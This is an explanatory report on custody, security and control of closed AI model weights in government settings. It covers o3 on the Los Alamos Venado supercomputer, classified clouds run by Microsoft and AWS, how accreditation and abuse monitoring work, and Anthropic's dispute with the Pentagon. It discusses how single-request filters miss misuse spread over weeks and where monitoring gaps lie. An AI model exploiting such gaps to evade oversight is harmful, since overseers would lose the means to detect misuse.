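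The argument over shut-off became less theoretical in June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost two models because of a letter from Washington. In an interview with Fortune (2026) the following month, Smith warned that people wouldn't buy American technology without "certainty of supply, continuity of supply". Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, defended the order, saying Europe had mistaken a response to a real security concern for a hostile attempt to cut it off. Both could be right, because losing service causes customers the same problem whatever the motive. In October SAP's finance chief, Dominik Asam, said that export controls and Europe's sovereignty debate were shaping what customers asked for, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026).

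The case for keeping a shut-off is that a developer may discover a dangerous capability or a broken safeguard only after delivering the model, or that the host may turn out to be careless or disloyal. American officials worried about G42 because it had owned shares in Chinese technology companies and used Huawei equipment. G42 sold its stakes in 2023 and said it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth at least $1.7 billion. But Bloomberg later reported that the investments had moved to another Abu Dhabi fund, also overseen by Sheikh Tahnoun.

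In Germany, the effect of a similar order against OpenAI would depend on where the weights are. If Delos forwards requests to Microsoft's servers, OpenAI and Microsoft could stop the service almost at once. If Delos holds a readable copy of the weights, it could keep running the model for a while without either company's help. But Delos would be taking a legal risk, and it would stop getting new models and perhaps Azure updates. A domestic operator can give the government time to find a replacement, but can't permanently end its dependence on an American supplier. France reduced this dependence by choosing a French developer, Mistral.

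In the UAE, Microsoft operates the machines, so it can presumably withdraw a model directly. The US government has less direct control. It can refuse future chips to companies that still need licences, or remove a company from the approved list. Chips already in the country would keep working, so these threats are strongest while the host country is still building its computing capacity. CSIS reports that Emirati officials accepted the security case for US controls but objected to how often the rules changed. One told the researchers, "as a partner we need stability".

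Using the threat also has drawbacks for the United States. Huawei was telling Emirati officials that slow American approvals proved the United States was unreliable, and a G42 executive complained that compliance costs were driving customers to less restricted competitors. Microsoft argued that approving the chips would bind the UAE to American technology because switching clouds is hard. CSIS doubted this because large AI companies have the engineers to work with several suppliers. A cautious government also has reason to avoid such lock-in, because it would make an American shut-off more damaging.

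A contract could narrow the dispute by naming the events that justify a shut-off, such as proven theft, and otherwise giving the host time to move to another model. No such clause is public in either case. Even if OpenAI or Microsoft agreed to one, it wouldn't bind the Commerce Department, which gave Anthropic no warning in June.

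## Los Alamos: OpenAI weights on a government supercomputer

An American nuclear weapons laboratory already holds OpenAI's weights, while it is unclear whether a German operator ever will. In May 2025, OpenAI delivered its o3 model by hand to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico to run on the Venado supercomputer, which now operates on a classified network. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has published their agreement.

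Los Alamos shares Venado with the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California and the Sandia laboratory in New Mexico. All three work on nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency in the US Department of Energy. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the NNSA.

### From the agreement to a classified network

Los Alamos National Laboratory already had ties to OpenAI. In July 2024, the lab described a planned test of how much OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people carry out standard biology experiments. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) had given its employees a chatbot that May, but only for unclassified questions.

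On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado (*Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). The o-series are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI listed mostly civilian uses, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid, but also promised to support the laboratories' nuclear security work. The announcement did not mention a classified network, but Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the same day that it would move Venado to one.

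Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built Venado and delivered it in March 2024, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024). It has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips, each combining a general-purpose processor with a GPU, and 920 superchips without GPUs. Google's appliance runs Gemini Flash on eight GPUs of the same generation. OpenAI hasn't published o3's size, but the model probably needs only a small part of Venado, leaving the rest free for simulations.

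The fullest public account of the delivery is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, by Joshua Keating. He visited the laboratory in January 2026, eight months after the delivery, so he relied on what others told him. He reported that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing o3's weights. OpenAI said little publicly at the time. In June 2025 its head of federal partnerships named the national laboratories as one of four government projects but gave few details, according to The Washington Times (2025).

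On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 after moving to a classified network "earlier this year". NNSA (2025) published nearly the same text but referred only to OpenAI's "latest o-series reasoning models".

The date of the move is uncertain. Vox put it in August, after the weights had arrived, but the laboratory said it happened "earlier this year", which would be an odd way to describe a move made that month. If the weights arrived first, while Venado was still doing open research, OpenAI engineers without security clearances could perhaps have helped to install and test the model. Once the machine was on the classified network, anyone working on it would have needed a clearance.

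### Delivering weights by hand

By carrying the weights to Los Alamos, OpenAI avoided sending them over the internet or connecting its own systems to the laboratory's. Even a model of several terabytes fits on a few portable drives. This method protects against hackers who intercept network traffic, but someone could steal the drives on the way. OpenAI hasn't said whether it encrypted the drives and sent the key separately.

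The armed guards protected the weights only on the way to the laboratory. To run o3, someone had to copy the weights onto the laboratory's storage and, if they were encrypted, decrypt them. After that, their security depended on how the laboratory had set up its machine. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's representative took the drives home or the laboratory kept them as a backup or destroyed them.

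### Who controls the copy

The laboratory's staff almost certainly administer Venado, since it is in a computing centre that the laboratory runs. They can probably copy the weights, unless OpenAI has found a way to prevent it. Google protects Gemini with a feature of Intel processors. Venado uses NVIDIA processors, so it would need a different mechanism, and neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has described one.

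Microsoft's role is less clear. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it would work with Microsoft on the deployment, and Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that they would deploy the model together. But Venado isn't a Microsoft cloud, and the laboratory's August announcement didn't mention Microsoft. Microsoft may have supplied some of the software for running the model, but this is a guess.

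Scientists at all three laboratories use o3 from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. They can send questions to Venado and get answers back, so Livermore and Sandia don't need their own copies of the weights. This limits the number of places where someone could steal them.

Los Alamos is a far more secure host than an ordinary company. It already has to protect nuclear secrets from foreign intelligence services, some of which presumably also want OpenAI's weights. Its computers have no connection to the wider internet. But a security clearance doesn't physically stop an administrator from copying the weights. Public accounts also don't give the network's classification level, so outsiders can't compare it with the Top Secret standard that RAND sets for SL5.

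| Subject | What OpenAI, the laboratory or Vox has disclosed | What is likely but undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and copying | OpenAI delivered o3's weights for installation on Venado | The laboratory's administrators can read and copy them |
| OpenAI staff | Researchers with clearances advise on AI safety | Some have visited the machine, but they don't run it |
| Updates | Nothing | OpenAI delivers new weights by hand |
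| Removal | Nothing | The laboratory deletes the weights and OpenAI relies on its word |
| Limits on use | "Careful and selective review of use cases" for nuclear work | The agreement lists approved or forbidden uses |
| Audits and reports | Nothing | Any inspector needs a clearance and the laboratory's permission |

If OpenAI found a flaw in o3, the fix could be installed only with the laboratory's agreement. The laboratory has good reason to cooperate because its scientists want better models. Gary Grider, who directs its high-performance computing, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". But that dependence also gives the laboratory a reason to resist giving up its current model.

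OpenAI probably couldn't take its copy of the model back, because a classified site normally can't release drives that have held secret data. It could instead ask the laboratory to certify that the model had been deleted, as Cohere's licence provides, or send a cleared employee to watch the deletion. The model will need to be removed when Venado is retired, if not before. Vox put the average life of a supercomputer there at three to five years, which for Venado would end between March 2027 and March 2029.

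Fine-tuning would complicate removal further. If the laboratory fine-tuned o3 on records of past nuclear tests, OpenAI would want to control the new weights but might not be allowed to see them, because they could contain classified information. Vox reported that data from the country's more than 1,000 nuclear tests is now used to train AI, but it didn't say whether o3 had been trained on it.

### What the scientists may use it for

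OpenAI described the laboratories' nuclear work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. In August, Los Alamos said it would use Venado to study how plutonium ages and to help ensure effective guardrails against biological threats.

Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI tools could help to design a new high explosive that wouldn't go off when dropped, and to make parts of the nuclear deterrent cheaper and easier to manufacture. He was talking about AI in general, not necessarily o3.

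Whether cheaper weapons parts fit OpenAI's description is debatable. A supporter of nuclear deterrence could argue that reliable, affordable weapons make war less likely. A critic could reply that OpenAI's announcement suggested work on safety and non-proliferation, not on making weapons easier to produce. The agreement may settle this, but its text and any list of approved uses are secret.

Vox's claim that the chatbot "now has access" to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear data should also be read with some caution. Scientists on a classified network can presumably include secret information in their questions. But Grider showed Keating magnetic tapes of nuclear data too sensitive to keep on an accessible network, so o3 probably can't search all of the laboratory's data.

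### What OpenAI can learn about a disconnected machine

Because Venado is disconnected from the internet, OpenAI can't monitor conversations remotely or tell whether the laboratory has fine-tuned the model, changed its safeguards or made another copy. The laboratory can keep detailed logs, but it decides who sees them.

Ordinary misuse monitoring would also work badly in a weapons laboratory. Asking o3 how to make an explosive less sensitive to shock might be a reason to investigate a user of a public service, but it is routine work for a scientist at Los Alamos. A filter that blocked such questions would make the model much less useful there. OpenAI may have supplied a version that refuses fewer questions, but neither party has said so.

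OpenAI's main source of information is probably its cleared researchers. The company promised that they would consult on AI safety, but its wording leaves unclear whether they also review the use cases or can veto one. A clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information, but they also need a work-related reason. A cleared researcher could therefore advise the laboratory without getting an account on Venado or reading any logs.

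Suppose the laboratory lets an OpenAI researcher read a month of logs. The researcher finds that o3 often makes confident mistakes about a particular explosive, and that one team has used the model for a purpose outside the agreement. The researcher can discuss both problems in full with cleared laboratory staff, and with cleared OpenAI colleagues who need to know. If the laboratory approves the wording, the researcher might tell other OpenAI staff that the model is unreliable in one area of chemistry and that one use fell outside the agreed limits.

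The researcher couldn't bring the questions or calculations back to OpenAI. OpenAI's engineers would have to reproduce the mistake with an unclassified example, and its managers would have to raise a possible breach without seeing the evidence. Disclosing that evidence without permission could be a crime. The researcher would also know only about activity that the laboratory had logged and chosen to show.

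Some facts about custody of the weights might be easier to report, such as how many administrators can read them and whether copying them requires a second person's approval. OpenAI could use these facts to judge the risk of theft without learning anything about nuclear weapons, though the laboratory may also classify details of its network security.

OpenAI has disclosed more about staff access under its later agreement with the Pentagon, which permits only cloud deployment. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company said that cleared engineers would be "forward-deployed" to help the government. It hasn't said whether anyone has such a post at Los Alamos.

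### Later models and other systems

In December 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy. *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the memorandum, which sets up information sharing and leaves specific projects to later agreements. Any custody terms for future models will probably be in those agreements. OpenAI also said it had deployed "advanced reasoning models" on Venado. The plural may mean that a second model had joined o3, but Vox named only o3 after visiting the following month.

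NNSA (2026) announced in July that HPE would build two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, using NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin platform. According to Vox, one is for weapons research and the other is for less sensitive science, partly to serve projects that lost their computer when Venado moved. There is no public confirmation that either will run OpenAI's models.

The three laboratories are also developing their own model. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, says commercial models often answer the laboratories' specialised questions poorly because they weren't trained on the laboratories' restricted data. In the prototype, each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the updated weights. Software averages the three sets of weights and returns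 the result for another round of training.

A memorandum between the laboratories covers how they manage data and transfer weights for their own model. They therefore already have written rules for moving weights between classified sites, which OpenAI could have asked them to adapt for o3.

In June 2026, the NNSA also announced a cloud service, set up with Amazon Web Services, for Secret/Restricted Data, a category of classified nuclear information (NNSA, 2026). It will connect the agency's laboratories and factories and host its first projects under the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to speed up science with AI, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*. The agency hasn't said whether it will run closed models there.

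At an Amazon event, the NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, argued that the government needs the cloud because it can no longer set the pace or the terms in AI, and a five-to-seven-year purchasing process would leave it behind (FedScoop, *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*). Replacing an old model could be easier in a cloud than on Venado, where someone has to carry in the new weights. But a developer that put its weights in the cloud might have to trust Amazon's administrators as well as the government's.

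## Microsoft and Amazon: models inside accredited classified clouds

OpenAI took its weights to Los Alamos in briefcases for use on a single supercomputer. Other agencies with classified networks can get closed models from Microsoft and Amazon, which run clouds that the US government has accredited for Secret and Top Secret information. The cloud company holds the weights, and the developer sees very little of what happens to them. Microsoft and Amazon were among the eight companies that made agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

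### From a remote model to a local copy

In June 2023, Microsoft's government customers used OpenAI's models by sending queries over an encrypted connection to Microsoft's commercial cloud. Microsoft recommended that they apply to turn off data logging so that the cloud kept no record of their queries. Queries can't be sent out from a network with no outside connection, so the operator of a classified cloud has to install a copy of the model's weights inside it.

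Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, received its approvals within about five months. DISA approved it in September 2024 for unclassified data at Levels 4 and 5. On 16 January 2025, Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced its approval for the Top Secret cloud, with GPT-4o among the available models. DISA authorised the service for Secret data (Level 6) in early February, according to Microsoft's April announcement, *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025). Microsoft made GPT-5.2 available in both classified clouds on 15 January 2026 (*Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government*, 2026).

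Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), says it has run a Top Secret region, or group of data centres, since 2014 and a Secret one since 2017. Its Bedrock service offers AI models from several developers. AWS added Bedrock to its Top Secret cloud in January 2025 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to its *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. It added Bedrock to the Secret region on 22 November 2025 with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 and two of Amazon's own models, according to its *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025).

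By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified systems off Claude after a dispute over use restrictions, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It is unclear whether Amazon has deleted Claude's weights from its classified regions or keeps them for other customers.

According to AWS's *Data protection*, an outside developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies it into a "Model Deployment Account" that the Bedrock team owns and operates. Each region has one such account per developer, so a model offered in several regions is stored in each of them. The developer can't access any of these accounts. The document describes Bedrock in general, but an air-gapped region must also have its own copy because it can't use one stored outside.

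Neither company explains how the weights get into the classified cloud. Files usually enter such networks through a one-way link or on media that staff have inspected. The developer may first deliver its model to an unclassified office at Microsoft or AWS, in which case the classified cloud doesn't protect the weights for part of the transfer.

Other contractors build on these services, which can put the model's developer even further from the user. Phillips named Palantir, a data-analysis company, as an early user of Azure OpenAI in both classified clouds. An officer using Palantir's software may be sending questions to OpenAI's model on Microsoft's machines, under contracts that OpenAI may not be a party to.

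### How a cloud gets accredited

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the general process in Special Publication 800-37 and catalogues security controls in Special Publication 800-53. Other documents adapt the process to particular kinds of secret. DISA's cloud security guide governs the Impact Levels, Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503 covers the intelligence agencies' computer systems, and ICD 705 covers the buildings and rooms where people handle the most sensitive intelligence.

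Accreditation starts with choosing security controls. For national security systems, officials follow Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems and rate how much harm would result if outsiders read the system's information, if someone altered it, or if users lost access to it. Each rating is low, moderate or high and has a corresponding set of controls from the NIST catalogue. Officials can then add or remove controls to suit the system.

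The operator puts the controls in place. Assessors who don't run the system then check them by reading the operator's documents, interviewing its staff and testing the equipment. If they find, for example, that former employees' accounts still work, they record the failure and the operator sets a date for fixing it.

A senior government official, the "authorising official", then reads the results, decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and personally signs for the decision. At Level 6, DISA gives the cloud a provisional authorisation that many military customers can rely on, but each customer's own authorising official must still approve the application the customer builds there. Microsoft's announcements don't name the officials who signed for Azure OpenAI.

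After approval, the operator must keep scanning for weaknesses and report incidents and major changes, and the official can withdraw the authorisation. It isn't clear whether a new model counts as a major change. Microsoft announced GPT-5.2 as "available" without mentioning a new authorisation, which suggests an approved service can add new models without repeating the whole process.

Microsoft says its Secret cloud has authorisations at Level 6, under ICD 503 and under the Pentagon's guide for special access programmes, which impose tighter limits than ordinary classification. Its Top Secret cloud has the last two of these authorisations and facilities accredited under ICD 705. Microsoft refers customers to their account representatives for details of several of these authorisations, so outsiders can't read the assessors' findings or learn whether anyone considered model theft.

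### Which controls also stop theft

Accreditation can protect the weights even if nobody had them in mind, because many of the controls apply to every file on the system.

| Area | Example of a control | Effect on theft of weights | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Background checks, security clearances and prompt removal of access when someone leaves | Makes it harder for a thief or foreign agent to get an administrator's job | A cleared administrator may still turn disloyal |
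| Facilities | ICD 705 rules on walls, locks, alarms and portable devices | Makes it hard to tamper with servers or carry drives out | Staff who maintain the servers need to get near them |
| Media | Limits on portable drives, and erasure or destruction before any leave the site | Stops an administrator from casually copying the model | Some staff have to move files between networks |
| Logging | Records of who opened or copied files, which staff must review | Helps investigators find out who took a copy | Someone has to notice in time |

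Classified networks also protect a model's files, because staff generally have to treat any file there as classified until someone reviews it for release. So an administrator couldn't excuse taking home a copy of GPT-5.2 by saying it contains no government secrets.

A determined insider is harder to stop. At SL3, RAND recommends that more than one person approve sensitive operations. NIST's catalogue includes such a control, but its standard set for high-impact systems omits it. An authorising official can add it and may have done so for these clouds, but the public record doesn't show this.

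Hardware could help by hiding the weights from the operator's own administrators, as Google's appliance is designed to hide them from customers. In GovCloud, its unclassified government cloud, AWS uses attestation to check the machines and claims that no operator at AWS or the developer can access weights "during inference", meaning while the model is producing answers. This claim doesn't cover the stored copy of the weights or establish that the classified regions work the same way.

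Microsoft offers confidential virtual machines in all its US government clouds, according to Directions on Microsoft (2024), an advisory firm that has since updated its account. Customers can use these machines to protect their own programs, but there is no public evidence on whether Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on them.

Authorised users could also collect a model's answers to train an imitation. AWS says it has opened its Secret cloud to cleared companies as well as government bodies, so more people could try this. But getting the answers out of a classified network would be difficult, and anyone able to query the same model commercially would have no reason to try.

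Microsoft advertises its Top Secret service as having the same AI capabilities that commercial customers get, so the weights of the same or similar models are also stored in clouds without cleared staff or air gaps. A thief would usually do better to attack one of those clouds. The classified copy therefore probably adds little to OpenAI's total risk of theft, but its strong protection doesn't make the model much safer overall. This applies less to a version made only for government, such as Claude Gov, because fewer copies of it exist elsewhere.

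### Do official documents treat weights as an asset?

The controls in the NIST catalogue protect information and systems in general, with no separate category for model weights. Ratings under Instruction 1253 normally depend on the government information the system will hold. An official could reasonably count the theft of a frontier model as harm to the nation and therefore demand more controls, but no public authorisation shows that an official has done so.

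*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published in April 2024 by the US National Security Agency and its partners, is guidance for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else. It advises them to isolate the stored weights, for example in a separate restricted zone or a hardware security module, and to harden every interface that gives access to them. This is close to what a developer would ask of a host, but a cloud doesn't have to follow the guidance to get accredited unless an official makes it a condition. The withdrawn export rule of January 2025 would have been binding, but only for certain transfers abroad.

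### What the operator owes the developer

Microsoft's promises to OpenAI about guarding the weights are in private contracts, as are Amazon's to Anthropic. A developer would presumably ask the cloud operator to limit which staff can access the weights, report any theft and delete old models. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, so each would also lose money if someone stole its partner's best model.

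Secrecy could hamper even a well-drafted duty to report theft. If an administrator copies a model from the Top Secret cloud, Microsoft has to tell the government, which may classify the details. OpenAI's managers might then hear only that a theft had occurred, or hear nothing until officials had decided what Microsoft could say. They would want to know which model was stolen and whether the copy had left the building, but both facts could be classified.

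Microsoft and AWS are much more open about what model developers can't access, because customers want that assurance. In Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, prompts, answers and training data stay inside the cloud, and OpenAI can't see them. AWS says model developers have no access to its deployment accounts, so they can't see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts.

A Bedrock customer can turn on logs that record each request, its answer and the identity that made the request. AWS tells customers that they own these logs and that neither AWS nor the model's developer can see them. If the customer leaves the logs off, there may be no detailed record. The developer probably receives only some billing totals.

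Developers' rules on use can still bind the customer. AWS's service terms require Bedrock customers to comply with the terms of each third-party model, according to an extract published by ConductAtlas. A GovCloud customer has to accept a model's licence through an ordinary AWS account before using the model, according to a guide on AWS re:Post, Amazon's help site. Licence acceptance must work some other way in an air-gapped region. Defence agencies can also buy these clouds through a Pentagon-wide contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, and may have negotiated different terms under it. Whichever terms apply, the developer would need AWS or the agency to tell it if they were breached.

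### How abuse monitoring changes

In Microsoft's commercial cloud, software checks for signs that a customer is misusing OpenAI's models, and Microsoft's staff can review stored prompts and answers. A customer can lose access for severe or repeated abuse. Microsoft says customers with very sensitive data can apply for an exemption from storage and human review.

Microsoft tells customers of Azure Government, its cloud for unclassified government work, that "not all features" of abuse monitoring are enabled there and that they must take reasonable measures to detect misuse themselves. Filters on prompts and answers are on by default, though an agency can apply to change them. Azure OpenAI stores no customer data there, so anyone investigating past conversations would need the agency's own records. Microsoft's wording was unchanged in a copy from April 2026.

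Microsoft hasn't published an equivalent account for the Secret and Top Secret clouds. Its cleared staff could in principle monitor use without letting any data out, but an intelligence agency has reason to object to a contractor reading its questions. The agencies probably do most of the monitoring themselves, as they must in Azure Government.

Amazon has recently moved towards closer monitoring, at least of ordinary customers. In the June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, monitoring was automatic, with no human review. AWS stored no prompts or answers, but reserved the right to share its classifiers' statistics with developers. Anthropic, for example, could have learned from these statistics that one kind of harmful request was becoming more common.

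AWS's later version is stricter about some capable models. AWS keeps flagged traffic for most OpenAI models for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for the same period, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. Some customers can get exemptions. AWS doesn't share the stored prompts and answers with the models' developers, and the later version no longer mentions sharing statistics.

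These rules may not apply in the classified regions. When Bedrock opened in the Top Secret cloud, AWS promised not to retain customers' content or share it with developers. That promise dates from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and AWS may have made other arrangements for later models. If the promise still holds, AWS can't do the kind of review there that it now considers necessary when commercial customers use the Fable models.

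A filter that checks one request at a time is a poor substitute for stored records. Suppose an analyst spends three weeks using a model to build a file on a journalist, in breach of the agency's rules. They ask for a summary of an article on Monday and a list of the journalist's colleagues on Thursday. Each request looks harmless, and only someone who compares them can see what the analyst is doing. In a classified cloud that keeps no content, only the agency can make that comparison, and only if it has turned on its own logs and assigned someone to read them.

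### Training on classified data

In 2026 the Pentagon was planning secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, which cited a defence official. A model can already process a classified report that a user includes in a question without retaining it in its weights, but training on such reports would change the weights.

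The company would supply a copy of its model, which would be trained on the government's data in a data centre accredited for classified projects. The company's employees would rarely see the data, and only if they had clearances. The Pentagon intended to test the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

This might be less new than it sounds. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would not use customers' data to fine-tune OpenAI models in its Top Secret cloud unless the customer chose to fine-tune them with its own training data. Agencies may therefore already have been able to fine-tune a closed model there, although Microsoft could have copied this wording from its commercial terms. The Pentagon's plan differs in that the developers themselves would help to train the models.

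The Pentagon would be the sole owner of the training data, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Neither summary identifies the owner of the resulting weights. Under the Pentagon's standard purchasing rules, its rights in software depend largely on who paid to develop it. A retrained model would be awkward to classify because the developer paid for the original training and the Pentagon might pay for the retraining. The Pentagon and developers can also negotiate their own terms for prototypes, but Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the contract papers released so far are heavily redacted. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes growing tension between the Pentagon and AI developers over intellectual property in late 2025.

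Even if the developer owned the new weights outright, it might have no right to remove them. US classification rules apply to secret information in a new form as well as to the original document. A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them later, so officials would probably classify the new weights as highly as the most sensitive data used to train them.

The developer would still have its original model, but it couldn't recover the improved version. It also couldn't easily have the copy destroyed, because the Pentagon would lose the results of its training along with the developer's weights.

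Low-rank adaptation would make it easier to separate the developer's weights from what the model learned from classified data. In this method, engineers leave the original weights unchanged and train a much smaller set of numbers, called an adapter, which adjusts the model's calculations. For a table of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers, a typical adapter might consist of two tables of 8,192 × 16 numbers each. Together they would hold about 262,000 numbers, 0.4 per cent of the original. The Pentagon could keep the adapter and delete the developer's weights when the licence ended. But the adapter would be useless without the original model, and a model sometimes learns less through an adapter than through full retraining. The reports don't indicate which method the Pentagon would use.

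Training on classified data could also increase the number of model copies. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a single model used across the department could reveal secrets to staff who lack the right clearance, according to Engadget. The Pentagon could prevent this by training a separate model for each group of people with the same access. If it trained models for five groups and ran each at two sites, the developer would have ten copies to protect.

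The government would guard these copies more carefully than an ordinary model, because the weights would contain its own secrets. During accreditation, officials would have to consider the risk of the model being stolen, which they may not do when the weights belong only to a supplier. But a foreign intelligence service would have more reason to attack, because stealing one file could give it both the developer's work and some of the Pentagon's secrets.

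## Anthropic: use restrictions on classified networks and the dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Its terms barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions, and excluded it from defence contracts when it refused. The lawsuits that followed have produced the best public evidence so far of what a developer can see and control once its model is running on a classified network.

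### Palantir, Amazon and Claude Gov

The Pentagon began using Claude through Palantir's software in November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a California court's decision. Once Amazon's classified clouds also offered Claude, an officer could be using Palantir's application on Amazon's machines, with Anthropic supplying only the model.

Anthropic also worked for the department directly, under a two-year agreement from July 2025 worth up to $200 million. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with a federal appeals court, Claude has authorisations for Impact Levels 4 and 5, both of which are unclassified. The Defense Department also vetted the company and some of its staff for 18 months, then gave them Top Secret clearances that allow Anthropic to support classified projects.

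The ordinary version of Claude refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages describing violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion column that draws on the court record. Such caution is reasonable in a public chatbot, but intelligence analysts work with this material routinely. Anthropic therefore trained separate models, called Claude Gov, which have different safeguards and handle classified material more readily. The department started using them in March 2025.

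### The two restrictions

Anthropic has never supplied a model without a usage policy. The Pentagon's version had an addendum written for government, and Anthropic says the department didn't object to it at first. The policy allowed Claude to be used for weapons development, foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). In the final negotiations, Anthropic offered to drop every restriction except the two on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

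Anthropic argued that Claude isn't reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Claude can make mistakes and behave unpredictably, and an error in such a weapon could kill civilians or American troops. Anthropic also argued that current law doesn't take account of how AI could be used for surveillance. For example, US agencies can buy some location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. A few analysts could never read millions of these records, but a model could combine them into a profile of each person. Law and policy don't clearly rule out autonomous weapons either. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the department can rewrite it.

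The government objected to a supplier deciding whether the military could use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in either use and called such surveillance illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

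This objection also has a practical side. A missile defence system that has to react within seconds might count as an autonomous weapon, and a search for a foreign spy's contacts might sweep in many Americans. The military's own lawyers settle such cases if the contract permits all lawful uses, but if it contains Anthropic's restrictions, the company may read them more broadly than the commander does. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) argued that a vendor can decline the government's business but creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful uses.

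Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier rather than agree to the company's terms, and he offered to help with an orderly handover. Congress could end most of the disagreement by prohibiting the two disputed uses, because "all lawful uses" would then exclude them.

### From negotiation to designation

According to Anthropic, the department first asked for "all lawful uses" in September 2025, when the two sides were discussing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts generally, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

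A military operation abroad made the dispute worse. RedState reported that Anthropic raised concerns about how the military had used Claude in the operation, and that defence officials then questioned whether they could depend on the model. Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, that January.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic called this paradoxical, since the designation would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use, while using the Act would imply that the government could not do without it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

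The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months.

Talks still continued. On 4 March Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close". Later that day Anthropic received Hegseth's formal notice, dated 3 March, that its products presented a supply-chain risk. The notice excluded Anthropic from the department's contracts and barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered officials to remove Claude within 180 days, by 2 September.

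### What Anthropic can see and change

Michael had written the risk analysis behind the designation. He accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" and claimed that it could disable Claude or secretly alter it before or during fighting. Whether Anthropic was technically able to do this became a central question in the lawsuits. The appeals court asked both sides to explain how Claude operates once the department has deployed it.

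Anthropic denies that it can see or control a deployed Claude, citing sworn statements quoted in its brief. According to those statements, its staff also cannot operate or consult the classifiers and other monitoring systems that run beside the model, and the company "does not have the ability to enforce the usage policy" on the department's networks. Anthropic can influence a model only before deployment, and the government tests each version first.

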